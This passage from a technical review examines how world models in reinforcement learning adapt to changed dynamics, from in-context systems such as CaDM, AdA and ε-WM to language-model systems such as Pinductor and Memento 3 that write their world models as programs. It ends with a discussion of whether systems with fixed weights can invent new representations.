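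*Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2020) introduced CaDM, which separates $g$ from $f$ explicitly. One network turns recent transitions into a context vector, and another uses that vector to predict the next state. During training, the vector also has to help predict the previous state, which makes it less likely to fit only the forward dynamics seen in training. The table shows average returns for a simulated running robot whose body mass varied. All three models chose actions by planning.

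| Model | Masses in the training range | Moderately outside | Far outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAL | 1,087 | 658 | 397 |
| Ensemble without context | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,423 |
| The same ensemble with CaDM | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 |

The context vector helped even in tests well outside the training range, though the return still fell by 44% at the extreme. It helped less when the robot had a disabled joint. In the most extreme of those tests, the ensemble scored 1,294 with CaDM and 1,228 without it.

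*Hidden Parameter Recurrent State Space Models For Changing Dynamics Scenarios* (2022) adds a latent parameter for the current dynamics to a recurrent state-space model. The resulting model, HiP-RSSM, groups systems with similar dynamics without needing labels.

AdA is the largest of these earlier systems. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained it in a 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). Tasks can have hidden rules, for example that two objects turn into a third when they come close together. On new tasks, AdA experimented to uncover the rules and improved within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. Like MuZero, it learns to predict rewards, values and policies a few steps ahead, but its predictions start from a transformer's encoding of a long history. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in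 the same tasks.

### Recognising an environment or learning a new one

*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a network might use its context. In environment recognition, the network has learned a model of each training environment and uses the context to identify which one it is in. In environment learning, it predicts directly from the context, in the simplest case by counting what followed each situation.

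They bound the error of each in a new environment $e_0$, for discrete observations and states and a context of $T$ steps that covers all states and actions evenly:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{recognition error} &\le \frac{A}{\sqrt T} + \min_{e}\ \mathrm{TV}(\hat p_e, p_{e_0})\\
\text{learning error} &\le \frac{B}{\sqrt T}
\end{aligned}
$$

TV is the total variation distance, $\hat p_e$ is the learned model of training environment $e$, and $p_{e_0}$ is the true distribution. $A$ grows with the number of training environments, and $B$ grows with the number of possible observations, states and actions. The minimum is the mismatch with the closest training environment, and no amount of context reduces it. For the network that has learned only the rates 0.2 and 0.8, the minimum is 0.3 in a building with a rate of 0.5.

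These are upper limits, so they don't prove which method a network will learn, but they suggest that many simple environments favour learning and a few complex ones favour recognition. Results from simulated cart-poles were consistent with this. A model trained on four cart-poles did well on those four and poorly on new ones. A model trained on 8,000 varied cart-poles did well on both, but needed more than ten steps of context to match the first model on the original four.

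Wang and colleagues also trained the world-model part of DreamerV3 on random mazes and compared it with L2World, their own model for long contexts. The table shows how accurately each model predicted the next image, in decibels. An increase of 3 decibels roughly halves the squared error.

| Model | Mazes in training | New maze, 1 frame of context | New maze, 1,000 frames | Familiar maze, 1,000 frames |
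|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 128 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 22.2 |
| DreamerV3 | 32,000 | 16.8 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| L2World | 128 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| L2World | 32,000 | 16.4 | 24.7 | 24.7 |

After training on 32,000 mazes, DreamerV3 made much better predictions as it explored a new one, but after training on only 128, it couldn't use its experience of the new maze at all. Every model trained on the same number of frames, so the difference comes from the variety of mazes. DreamerV3's recurrent state can therefore adapt to a new place if its training was varied enough. But much of what varies between mazes is layout and texture, so this is closer to remembering a map than to inferring a new rule.

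### New combinations of known rules

*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests a world model on a grid where hidden rules change what an agent's commands do. One rule turns every command by 90 degrees, and another adds a wind that pushes the agent south. The researchers trained the model on nine single rules, then froze its weights and tested it on ten pairs of rules that had never appeared together in training. Without context, the model predicted the agent's next position correctly 31.6% of the time. With 256 example transitions in its context, this rose to 69.3%.

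To find out what the model used, they altered the examples in a separate set of runs:

| Context | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| Right rules, same map | 69.1% |
| Right rules, different map | 69.1% |
| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0% |
| Right rules, actions assigned to the wrong transitions | 40.2% |
| Right rules, transitions in reverse order | 69.1% |

The model clearly used the results of actions, not the map's appearance. The last row follows from its design, which treats the examples as an unordered set and so would prevent it from predicting the door that opens at every third step. It could learn that an open door shuts next, but when the door is shut, it could only give a probability of 0.5 that it opens next, because the picture doesn't show how long the door has been shut and the model doesn't count steps.

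In some cases, the model also adapted to parameter values outside its training range. In a task where the agent pushes a mass, the model was trained on forces scaled by 2 or 3 in either direction and tested at 4. Its accuracy at picking the right next picture from 64 candidates rose from 11.7% without context to 32.9% with it.

Average accuracy can rise even when a model misses a new rule. A "row gate" blocks sideways moves in every second row. Yan and colleagues trained the model on gates in odd rows and in columns, then tested it on a gate in even rows. Context raised its overall accuracy from 66.8% to 87.3%, but on the moves that the gate should have blocked, about an eighth of the total, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 0.4%. The model got almost everything else right, so it had in effect adapted to a grid without a gate. This fits most of the evidence in the context but leaves out the even-row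 gate, the only new feature. We can't tell from the scores whether the model's family lacked that gate or the context failed to select it.

More training didn't reliably help. With larger training budgets, context generally improved accuracy more. But in five of six training runs, the error in predicted latent states rose late in training on unseen pairs while it kept falling on familiar rules. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with four cart-poles, an early version of the model similarly did better on new cart-poles than the final version. Longer training can evidently make a model rely more on the environments it knows.

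### ε-WM: fast and slow corrections

A robot whose joint fails mid-movement has to adapt within a few steps, but without overreacting to a bump. Zhang and colleagues designed ε-WM for this problem in November 2026. It has three expert networks that predict the robot's next state, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes. The weights of all four are fixed after the first stage of training. A second stage trains more networks to turn prediction errors into corrections, after which their weights are fixed too.

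At each step of the context, ε-WM compares every expert's prediction with what happened. The error $\varepsilon_j$ updates two internal states per expert, a fast one $F$ and a slow one $S$. In simplified form,

$$
\begin{aligned}
F_{j+1} &= 0.8\,F_j + 0.2\,u(\varepsilon_j)\\
S_{j+1} &= \tanh\left(S_j + \kappa_j\, v(\varepsilon_j)\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $u$ and $v$ are learned functions that also depend on the situation. The fast state loses half its size in about three steps, so the effect of a bump soon fades. The slow state has no decay, so errors that keep pointing the same way accumulate. Its step size $\kappa_j$ is large when the slow state is uncertain and small when the errors are noisy. The errors also shift weight between the experts, without gradients. When ε-WM then predicts 40 steps ahead with no new observations, the expert weights and slow states keep their last values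 while the fast states fade.

Zhang and colleagues compared ε-WM with ten other models on five simulated datasets in which joints failed, loads changed or friction varied. ε-WM's error was 16% to 34% lower than that of the next-best model, which was always ReBAL or MOLe. The table shows three of the datasets. An error of 1 is about what a model would get by always predicting the average state.

| What changes | Plain network, no memory | DreamerV3-style | ReBAL | MOLe | ε-WM |
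|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leg joint of a running robot fails | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.204 | 0.124 |
| Gravity, damping and body mass | 0.279 | 0.372 | 0.249 | 0.320 | 0.208 |
| Mass, friction and motor strength of a hopping robot | 0.095 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 0.075 | 0.050 |

As intended, the slow state on the two robot arms and the hopping robot moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far in the four steps after a lasting change as in the four steps before it, and no farther than usual after a brief disturbance. ε-WM also keeps its adaptation during the rollout. When predictions began 20 to 30 steps after a change, its updates removed 33% of the error at the 40th predicted step. ReBAL's removed only 1% to 9%, because its recurrent state keeps updating on its own predictions.

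ε-WM's lead was smaller outside the training range. When gravity, damping and mass took values beyond those in training, its error was at least 5.9% lower than that of any other method tested. On recordings of real drone flights with engine or control faults, its error was at least 13.1% lower.

ε-WM works only on short lists of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and extending it to images is future work. It also clears its memories before each context of 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds, so it doesn't build up knowledge over a longer period. Its family is small, too. Once the fast states have faded, the adaptation consists of three slow numbers for each of three experts and the weights between the experts, which makes 11 independent numbers. That may be plenty for a heavier load or a weak motor, but the changes in the tests were also of the kinds that ε-WM had trained on.

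### What DreamerV3 and MuZero can do

DreamerV3 has a recurrent state, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it has no explicit mechanism for handling changed dynamics. In their tests, the DreamerV3-style model did no better than the plain network without memory on any of the five simulated datasets, even though its training data contained the same changes. The model had only about 0.7 million parameters, so a full-sized DreamerV3 might do better. The maze results show that varied training can make DreamerV3's recurrent state useful in a new environment. However, DreamerV3 usually trains on one task in one environment, where nothing rewards it for working out which rules apply.

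DreamerV3 could also lose an adaptation during a rollout, as ReBAL does, because it updates its recurrent state on its own samples. Even if the model adapts, the policy will respond only if it was trained in rollouts with varied dynamics.

MuZero depends on the history in its input, which in Atari covers only the last 32 frames. If a visit to the motor room took ten frames, and the designers kept the history between visits, MuZero could learn from at most three complete visits. Even if the motor ran on all three, the estimated probability that it runs, starting from a uniform prior, could only reach 4/5. A longer memory would remove this limit, and AdA shows that an agent can predict rewards, values and policies and still adapt to new rules. AdA also trained on a vast range of tasks, while each published MuZero agent trained on a single game.

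### How much can a fixed family contain?

Fixed weights do allow only a choice from a fixed family, but how restrictive this is depends on the family. A processor can run a new program without changing its circuits. Similarly, a network that had learned to tally what follows each situation could adapt to any rule that depends on the situations it distinguishes. If it distinguishes situations by both the lamp and the wall colour, four tallies are enough to learn that the door now depends on the walls, even if no designer listed that rule. AdA's designers wrote a general form for hidden rules and generated tasks from it automatically, so they couldn't have listed every rule AdA might meet.

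In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026) consider ordinary in-context learning to take little compute but to be limited in what it can express. In their system, CLAW, a second network takes in a few seconds of experience and generates small additions to the world model's weights. CLAW adapted better than both in-context learning and gradient updates in simulated walking and object-handling tasks. Whether the world model's weights count as fixed depends on the definition, since the original weights don't change but the effective ones do. The family argument applies either way. The additions play the role of $c$, and because the network that generates them is fixed, CLAW's family is richer but still closed.

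A large family also doesn't help if the model can't use the context to select the right member. Yamin and colleagues proved that agents that succeed in two environments requiring different actions must have memories that distinguish them, but a network acquires such a memory only if its training rewards it. So far, models have mostly adapted to new arrangements of familiar elements, such as two known rules at once, a stronger version of a known force, or a new maze. The model failed to adapt to the even-row gate, even though it was just as close to the training rules.

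For the electrician's rewiring, the network's training history therefore matters more than its behaviour. A network trained on both kinds of wiring would only be inferring a variable it already represents. Suppose instead that a network had trained only on doors that follow the motor, in rooms where wall colour never mattered. If it then began to predict the door from wall colour with its weights fixed, that would be much stronger evidence of structural revision.

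## Can a system with fixed weights propose a different representation?

A network that starts to predict the door from the wall colour, with its weights fixed, may just be lucky or may have had the variable already. A convincing case of structural revision should meet six criteria:

1. Nobody listed the new variable or rule as an option in advance.
2. Persistent error prompted the change, not a schedule or a signal that the task is different.
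3. The revised model predicts new data better than the old one did.
4. The revision lasts beyond the episode that prompted it.
5. The system keeps what it could already do. After learning the new wiring, it should still know the layout of the room.
6. The trained weights are the same before and after.

The published designs of MuZero and DreamerV3 have no component that proposes representations. Their designers chose the form of the latent state, and training determined the functions that compute it. With their weights fixed, both systems are limited to a fixed family of models, as ε-WM is.

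*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts world models by what an agent can do with them at a given moment. A "Predictor" predicts one step, and a "Simulator" predicts many steps well enough to compare plans. The missing ability belongs to the "Evolver", which revises its own model when predictions fail systematically and replanning within the existing structure can't fix the problem. It must also validate the revision before using it. The paper counts online adaptation among the early forms of this ability, so an Evolver may change its weights. The sixth criterion therefore adds a requirement that the paper's definition doesn't include.

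### Adding a counter to a program

A system can meet the sixth criterion by keeping its world model outside the network as a program, because it can then add a variable by writing a few lines of code.

Take the door that opens at every third step, a change that a detector can notice without finding the pattern. The best model that gives the same probability at every step says 1/3, and its average surprise is

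$$-\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13 - \tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23 \approx 0.92 \text{ bits per step}$$

which is the 0.64 nats from before in different units. A model that also uses whether the door is open now has to guess only when it is shut, which lowers the average to 0.67 bits. A count of the steps since the last opening removes the loss completely:

```python
# Old rule
def chance_of_opening(state):
    return 1/3

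# New rule
def chance_of_opening(state):
    return 1 if state.steps_since_open == 2 else 0

def update(state, door_is_open):
    if door_is_open:
        state.steps_since_open = 0
    else:
        state.steps_since_open += 1
```

The new rule makes the program longer, and a long enough program can fit almost any record. The minimum description length principle accounts for this by adding the program's length in bits to the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. The counter saves 0.92 bits per step, so it is worth adding once the total saving exceeds the length of the extra code in bits.

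The number of bits needed to describe the edit depends on how one encodes the program. The edit adds a little under 200 characters. At 8 bits per character, it takes about 1,600 bits, and the counter saves that many after roughly 1,740 steps. But a language model trained on a lot of code assigns some edits much higher probability than others, and an edit with probability $p$ takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the model would write this edit once in 1,000 attempts, the edit takes about 10 bits, and the counter saves that many after 11 steps.

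A rule that lists the openings so far, at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12, also has no loss on the first 12 steps. But it fails at step 15, and each repair makes it longer. The preference for short programs rules it out because of its length, even before it fails.

### From WorldCoder to models with hidden states

In the main working approach, a language model with fixed weights writes the world model as a program. The system runs the program on recorded experience and returns any mismatches to the language model, which writes a corrected version. WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) writes Python programs for an environment's dynamics and repairs them when they mispredict an observed transition. PoE-World (2025) multiplies the predictions of many small programs, called "experts". In principle, this makes local revision easy, because a new rule can be added as one more expert.

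WorldCoder assumes that the agent can observe the full state, as Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, point out. It could not handle the hidden motor. Their own system, Pinductor, is for partially observable environments, where the model needs hidden variables and probabilities. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard formal description of such an environment.)

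Pinductor starts from ten recorded episodes that the researchers collected by hand. A language model writes four pieces of code: how an episode starts, how the state changes, what the agent observes, and what reward it gets. To score the code, Pinductor simulates many possible hidden states, called particles, alongside the recorded actions. It weights each particle by how closely its predicted observation $o'$ matches the real one $o$:

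$$\text{weight} \propto e^{-d(o',\,o)/\kappa}$$

where $d$ is a distance between observations and $\kappa$ sets how tolerant the score is. With $\kappa = 1$, a particle at distance 2 counts for 0.14 times as much as a perfect match. The language model then receives the score along with the worst failures and rewrites the code. Pinductor plans with one of the best programs and keeps refining it as new episodes arrive.

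Six and colleagues tested Pinductor on five small grid worlds, a block-stacking task and the game Minesweeper. Their main comparison was with POMDP Coder, a similar system that is given the true hidden states during learning. On easy Minesweeper, the two had average rewards of 0.68 and 0.72, and each won 67% of games. On the grid worlds, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Pinductor played only three episodes beyond its demonstrations. DreamerV3, which received the same demonstrations and then played 1,000 episodes, did better on two of the grid worlds, worse on one, and about the same on the other two.

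The rewriting was essential. A single attempt by the language model won 8% of episodes in a grid world with lava and 5% in one with four rooms, while the full loop won 83% and 80%, respectively.

Pinductor falls short of the first criterion because the researchers supply a list of typed fields for the hidden state, such as the agent's position and the object it carries. In the motor room, such a list might include the motor. The language model would then have to work out what the motor does, but not that something is hidden behind the wall. Pinductor also had trouble correcting an error in the block-stacking task. The demonstrations didn't show what the gripper does at the end of the row, and further play didn't reliably fix the wrong guess. Pinductor won 60% of these episodes, while POMDP Coder won all of them.

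### Memento 3

Memento 3, from October 2026, comes closer to meeting the criteria. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO 3*, built it around a rulebook in plain English, which records what the agent currently believes about objects, actions and goals. The language model translates the rulebook into Python, and a planner searches the resulting program for a way to win. Each real action leads through the same loop:

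1. The agent compares what happened with the program's prediction. At the first mismatch it stops following its plan.
2. The language model decides whether the rule was wrong or the code failed to implement it.
3. If the rule was wrong, the language model revises the rulebook and then the code. Otherwise it repairs only the code.
4. The system replays the entire record of the game. The new program must reproduce every cell of every recorded picture, and the language model must judge that the code matches the rulebook.

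Several programs may pass this check. If every wall so far has been in column 7, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the record equally well. Memento 3 prompts the language model to prefer the shorter rulebook and code, which approximates minimum description length without counting bits. Memento 3 also keeps every earlier version of both, so the language model can look up ideas it has already rejected.

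In one game, the rulebook went through 11 versions. An early version described symbols by their pixel coordinates. After some interaction, the language model replaced the coordinates with boxes around whole symbols and treated a rotated symbol as the same letter. This changed the rulebook's variables, not just their values, and nobody had given the language model a list of the new variables.

Memento 3 meets the other criteria to different degrees. The rulebook persists across attempts and levels of a game, the replay protects everything in the record, and the language model's weights never change. The second criterion is easy to meet because the games are deterministic, so a single incorrect cell proves that the program is wrong. The evidence on the third criterion is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues report scores and action counts instead of prediction errors on new data before and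 after each revision.

The replay check addresses a weakness of language models, which can start to misapply a rule after learning an exception to it. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) taught seven models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that multiples of 2 are "positive", leaving out multiples of 4. The models generally extended the rule to multiples of 4. Park and Choi then showed them that multiples of 4 are "negative". The models learned the exception but also began to mislabel other even numbers, which should have stayed positive. They mislabelled multiples of 5, another positive group, less. This happened with both fine-tuning and examples in the context, so keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent it. In a program, the exception is one extra condition, and a replay would catch any damage to recorded cases, but not to cases that never came up.

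### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores establish

Zhao and colleagues tested Memento 3 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how agents learn unfamiliar rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal. Later levels often add new rules. The score for level $\ell$ compares the human action count $h_\ell$ with the agent's count $a_\ell$:

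$$e_\ell = \min\left\{1.15,\ (h_\ell/a_\ell)^2\right\}$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 0.25 for the level. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game can't exceed 100. The table covers the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in all.

| System | Levels cleared | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Continual Harness | 64 | 20.5 |
| DreamTeam | 98 | 38.1 |
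| OPINE-World | 160 | 78.4 |
| NOOA | 170 | 85.1 |
| baseline1 | 183 | 99.0 |
| Memento 3 | 183 | 100.0 |

Memento 3 used 7,518 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline and 8,347 for baseline1, an earlier system that also writes its world model in Python. Claude Opus 5, the language model inside Memento 3, scored 59.3 points lower than Memento 3 when run with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard setup, but that run used a lower reasoning effort setting.

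It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the world model. Removing the rulebook but keeping the program made little difference on the three games tested, where the agent still cleared every level and used 677 actions instead of 617. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study of baseline1 by its designer, Sergey Rodionov, which found that exact checking helped consistently but that requiring an executable model didn't always improve play. They conclude that clearing the public games can't show how much a world model contributes, since strong language models now clear them with several designs.

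Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping two models that share one record and take turns guiding the agent, so that play would be more likely to expose a wrong model. In the one game they tested, this reduced the number of actions from 899 to 597.

Memento 3 also learned to play Atari Pong. Its first rule for how the ball bounces off a paddle didn't allow horizontal returns. After the ball hit the centre of the paddle and came back horizontally, the language model replaced the rule with a formula, and further bounces led to a third version. The finished controller won all three test games 21 to 0 without calling the language model. Learning took 9,504 frames, against 400,000 for EfficientZero, which scored 20.1. But Pong is one of the best-known video games, so the language model had probably learned much about its rules in training.

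### Other tests of model revision

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues published recordings of 64 people thinking aloud as they played the same 25 games. They compared 144 winning human runs with runs by language models. In winning runs by three model-based or memory-based systems, they found 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and saw the agents correct 451 of them, or 76%. People corrected 11 of 15. The human count is small partly because people don't voice every belief, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The counts also cover only winning runs, which excludes any run that an uncorrected error ruined. Still, the agents won with 142 wrong conclusions that they were never seen to correct, so winning a game doesn't require a correct model of it.

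People and the language models both relied on what they already knew. People drew analogies to things outside the game in 26% of runs and the language models in 22%. One agent recognised a game as a version of the puzzle Lights Out. The language models correctly described 7% to 11% of the rules before seeing them take effect, compared with 4% for people. People had no particular hypothesis for 41% of the actions they took to gather information, compared with 11% for the language models.

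Ying, Collins and colleagues had already proposed in 2025 that researchers test adaptive world models with novel games. Liu and colleagues suggest making such games harder with hidden states, delayed effects and rules that contradict common sense. The door that opens at every third step would be a very simple example of a hidden state, because no single picture shows the count.

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested whether improvements last. Their agents had fixed weights and started every game with an empty context, but inherited notes, strategies and Python tools from earlier rounds. After 16 training games, the same language model revised this collection, and the researchers tested it on separate games. Over 20 rounds of chess against a strong program, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 37.5% to 73.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from near 0 to 36.9%. Several other models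 barely improved, often because they didn't use relevant tools they had already saved. Gains were generally smaller against stronger opponents.

The agents sometimes lost skill they had gained. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until the last round, when an error in a tool it had written sharply reduced its performance. Singh and colleagues measured playing strength, and the models already knew the rules of chess. Their results are therefore evidence about whether written revisions last and carry over to new games, not about whether the agents can discover a missing variable.

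A benchmark from May 2026 addresses that question more directly. Olivieri and Hernández (2026), in *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, distinguish deforming a theory, which adjusts it within its existing language, from extending it with a new constraint, quantity or kind of law. One of their cases is the addition of velocities. In everyday mechanics, half the speed of light plus half the speed of light makes the full speed of light. Relativity gives

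$$w = \frac{u+v}{1+uv/c^2}$$

which comes to 0.8 of the speed of light. At low speeds the two rules almost agree. Their method fits each candidate theory separately to the old and the new conditions, and checks whether the two fits agree where the conditions overlap. It then adds up the prediction errors, this disagreement, any broken constraints, any failure to recover the old theory as a special case, and a cost for each new resource. The candidate with the lowest total wins. The intended change usually came first.

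In the motor room, changing the motor's rate would be a deformation, and adding the wall colour would be an extension. The method could be used to determine which change the evidence supports, with a penalty that discourages needless additions. But someone has to supply both candidates, so success on this benchmark doesn't meet the first criterion. Olivieri and Hernández present the benchmark as a test of diagnosis rather than invention.

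### Is the new representation really new?

Whether Memento 3 proposes new representations depends on what counts as the system. Zhao and colleagues count the record, the rulebook and the program together as the agent's learning state. On this view, the system changed its representation when it replaced pixel coordinates with symbols, even though the language model's weights stayed fixed. The Pong controller supports this view because it plays without the language model, so whatever the system learned about bounces is in the program.

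Xu, Dai and Zhang disagree in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026). They compare an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory to a novice with a growing stack of notes. Each session starts from the same network, and the agent loses what it has learned if someone takes away the notes. They call this the "frozen novice" problem. The network also still combines ideas by the rules it learned in training.

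They add a theorem about combining concepts. Suppose there are $N$ possible pairs of concepts, memory holds the right answers for $n$ of them, and the frozen model gets a fraction $\bar\alpha$ of the other pairs right with the help of retrieved examples. Then

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha$$

With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs. If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.6, the agent needs at least 143 stored answers to reach 90% accuracy. A learner that updates its weights may need far fewer if the rule for combining concepts is simple, because it can learn the rule instead of the cases.

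The theorem doesn't apply if the frozen model can infer the rule from examples, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because $\bar\alpha$ then reaches the target. A correct program has the same effect, since running it answers all 190 pairs once memory contains the rule as code. They also accept that written rules and programs can generalise perfectly, and they haven't compared the two kinds of learning experimentally on leading models with equal computing power. Their remaining claim, that the skill depends on the notes, is true, but a trained network's skill depends on its weights in the same way.

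A better argument for the frozen novice is that the language model may only be recombining familiar concepts, since its training data contained many counters, walls and rotated letters. Writing a counter into one program also doesn't make the network better at proposing counters next time. Notes can partly make up for this, as the chess results show, but only if the model uses them.

Defenders of the whole-system view can reply that people also build new concepts from old ones, and that recombination isn't much of a limit in a general programming language, since Python can express any rule a computer can follow. AXIOM can add objects and motions but no new kind of component. The set of possible programs is fixed in advance, but it is far broader than what ε-WM can express by adjusting a few numbers.

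In practice, the system is limited mainly by which programs the language model is likely to write. Choosing a representation and inventing one therefore differ in degree, and the difference can be measured roughly in bits, with each bit halving the probability that the language model writes the program. When Six and colleagues sent Pinductor's language model the same request 50 times, 36% of its replies contained an exactly correct model of the block-stacking task. Given the evidence in the request, that probability corresponds to about 1.5 bits, so finding the correct program took hardly any search. A rule that the language model would write once in a trillion attempts corresponds to about 40 bits. Python could express it, but the system would be unlikely to find it without many useful intermediate steps.

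This third position fits the evidence best. Memento 3 adds variables that nobody listed for it, but in games whose parts are familiar. To show greater invention, researchers would need environments with rules to which the language model assigns very low probability, and would need to measure that probability before the agent starts to play.

### Why perception remains the hard case

ARC-AGI-3 suits programs unusually well. Each cell has one of a few colours, code can read it directly, and a single wrong cell refutes a rule. In a camera image, nearly every pixel differs slightly from any prediction, so the system has to decide which differences matter. Even in Pong, whose picture contains little besides a ball and two paddles, Memento 3's program kept making small errors in drawing the picture and predicting paddle movements. Zhao and colleagues therefore used replay there to diagnose errors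 rather than as a strict test.

Randomness causes a similar problem. In the motor room, the motor runs at random, so a program that modeled it correctly would fail an exact replay, while a program that listed its past outcomes would pass. Pinductor avoids this by scoring probabilities, but researchers supply the fields of the hidden state and write a new distance measure for each kind of environment. In preliminary tests on CartPole, where observations are continuous numbers, Pinductor did poorly. Some of its programs had sensible equations of motion, which suggests that the difficulty was fitting their parameters.

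The hardest problem is recovering a variable that the perception system has already discarded. If the system stores the original pictures, it can write new code to measure the wall colour in them and check whether the door depended on it. Averaging the pixels of a wall is easy, but writing code that recognises a worn hinge or a slippery floor from video is much harder. The system would probably rely on a trained vision network for that, and the network may also leave out the relevant detail.

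Attaching a program to DreamerV3's latent state would run into this limit and a second one. The latent numbers have no labels, and a probe can find the lamp among them only if someone already knows to look for a lamp. The program-writing systems above all start from grid cells, supplied fields or the simple pictures of Pong rather than from an unlabeled latent state.
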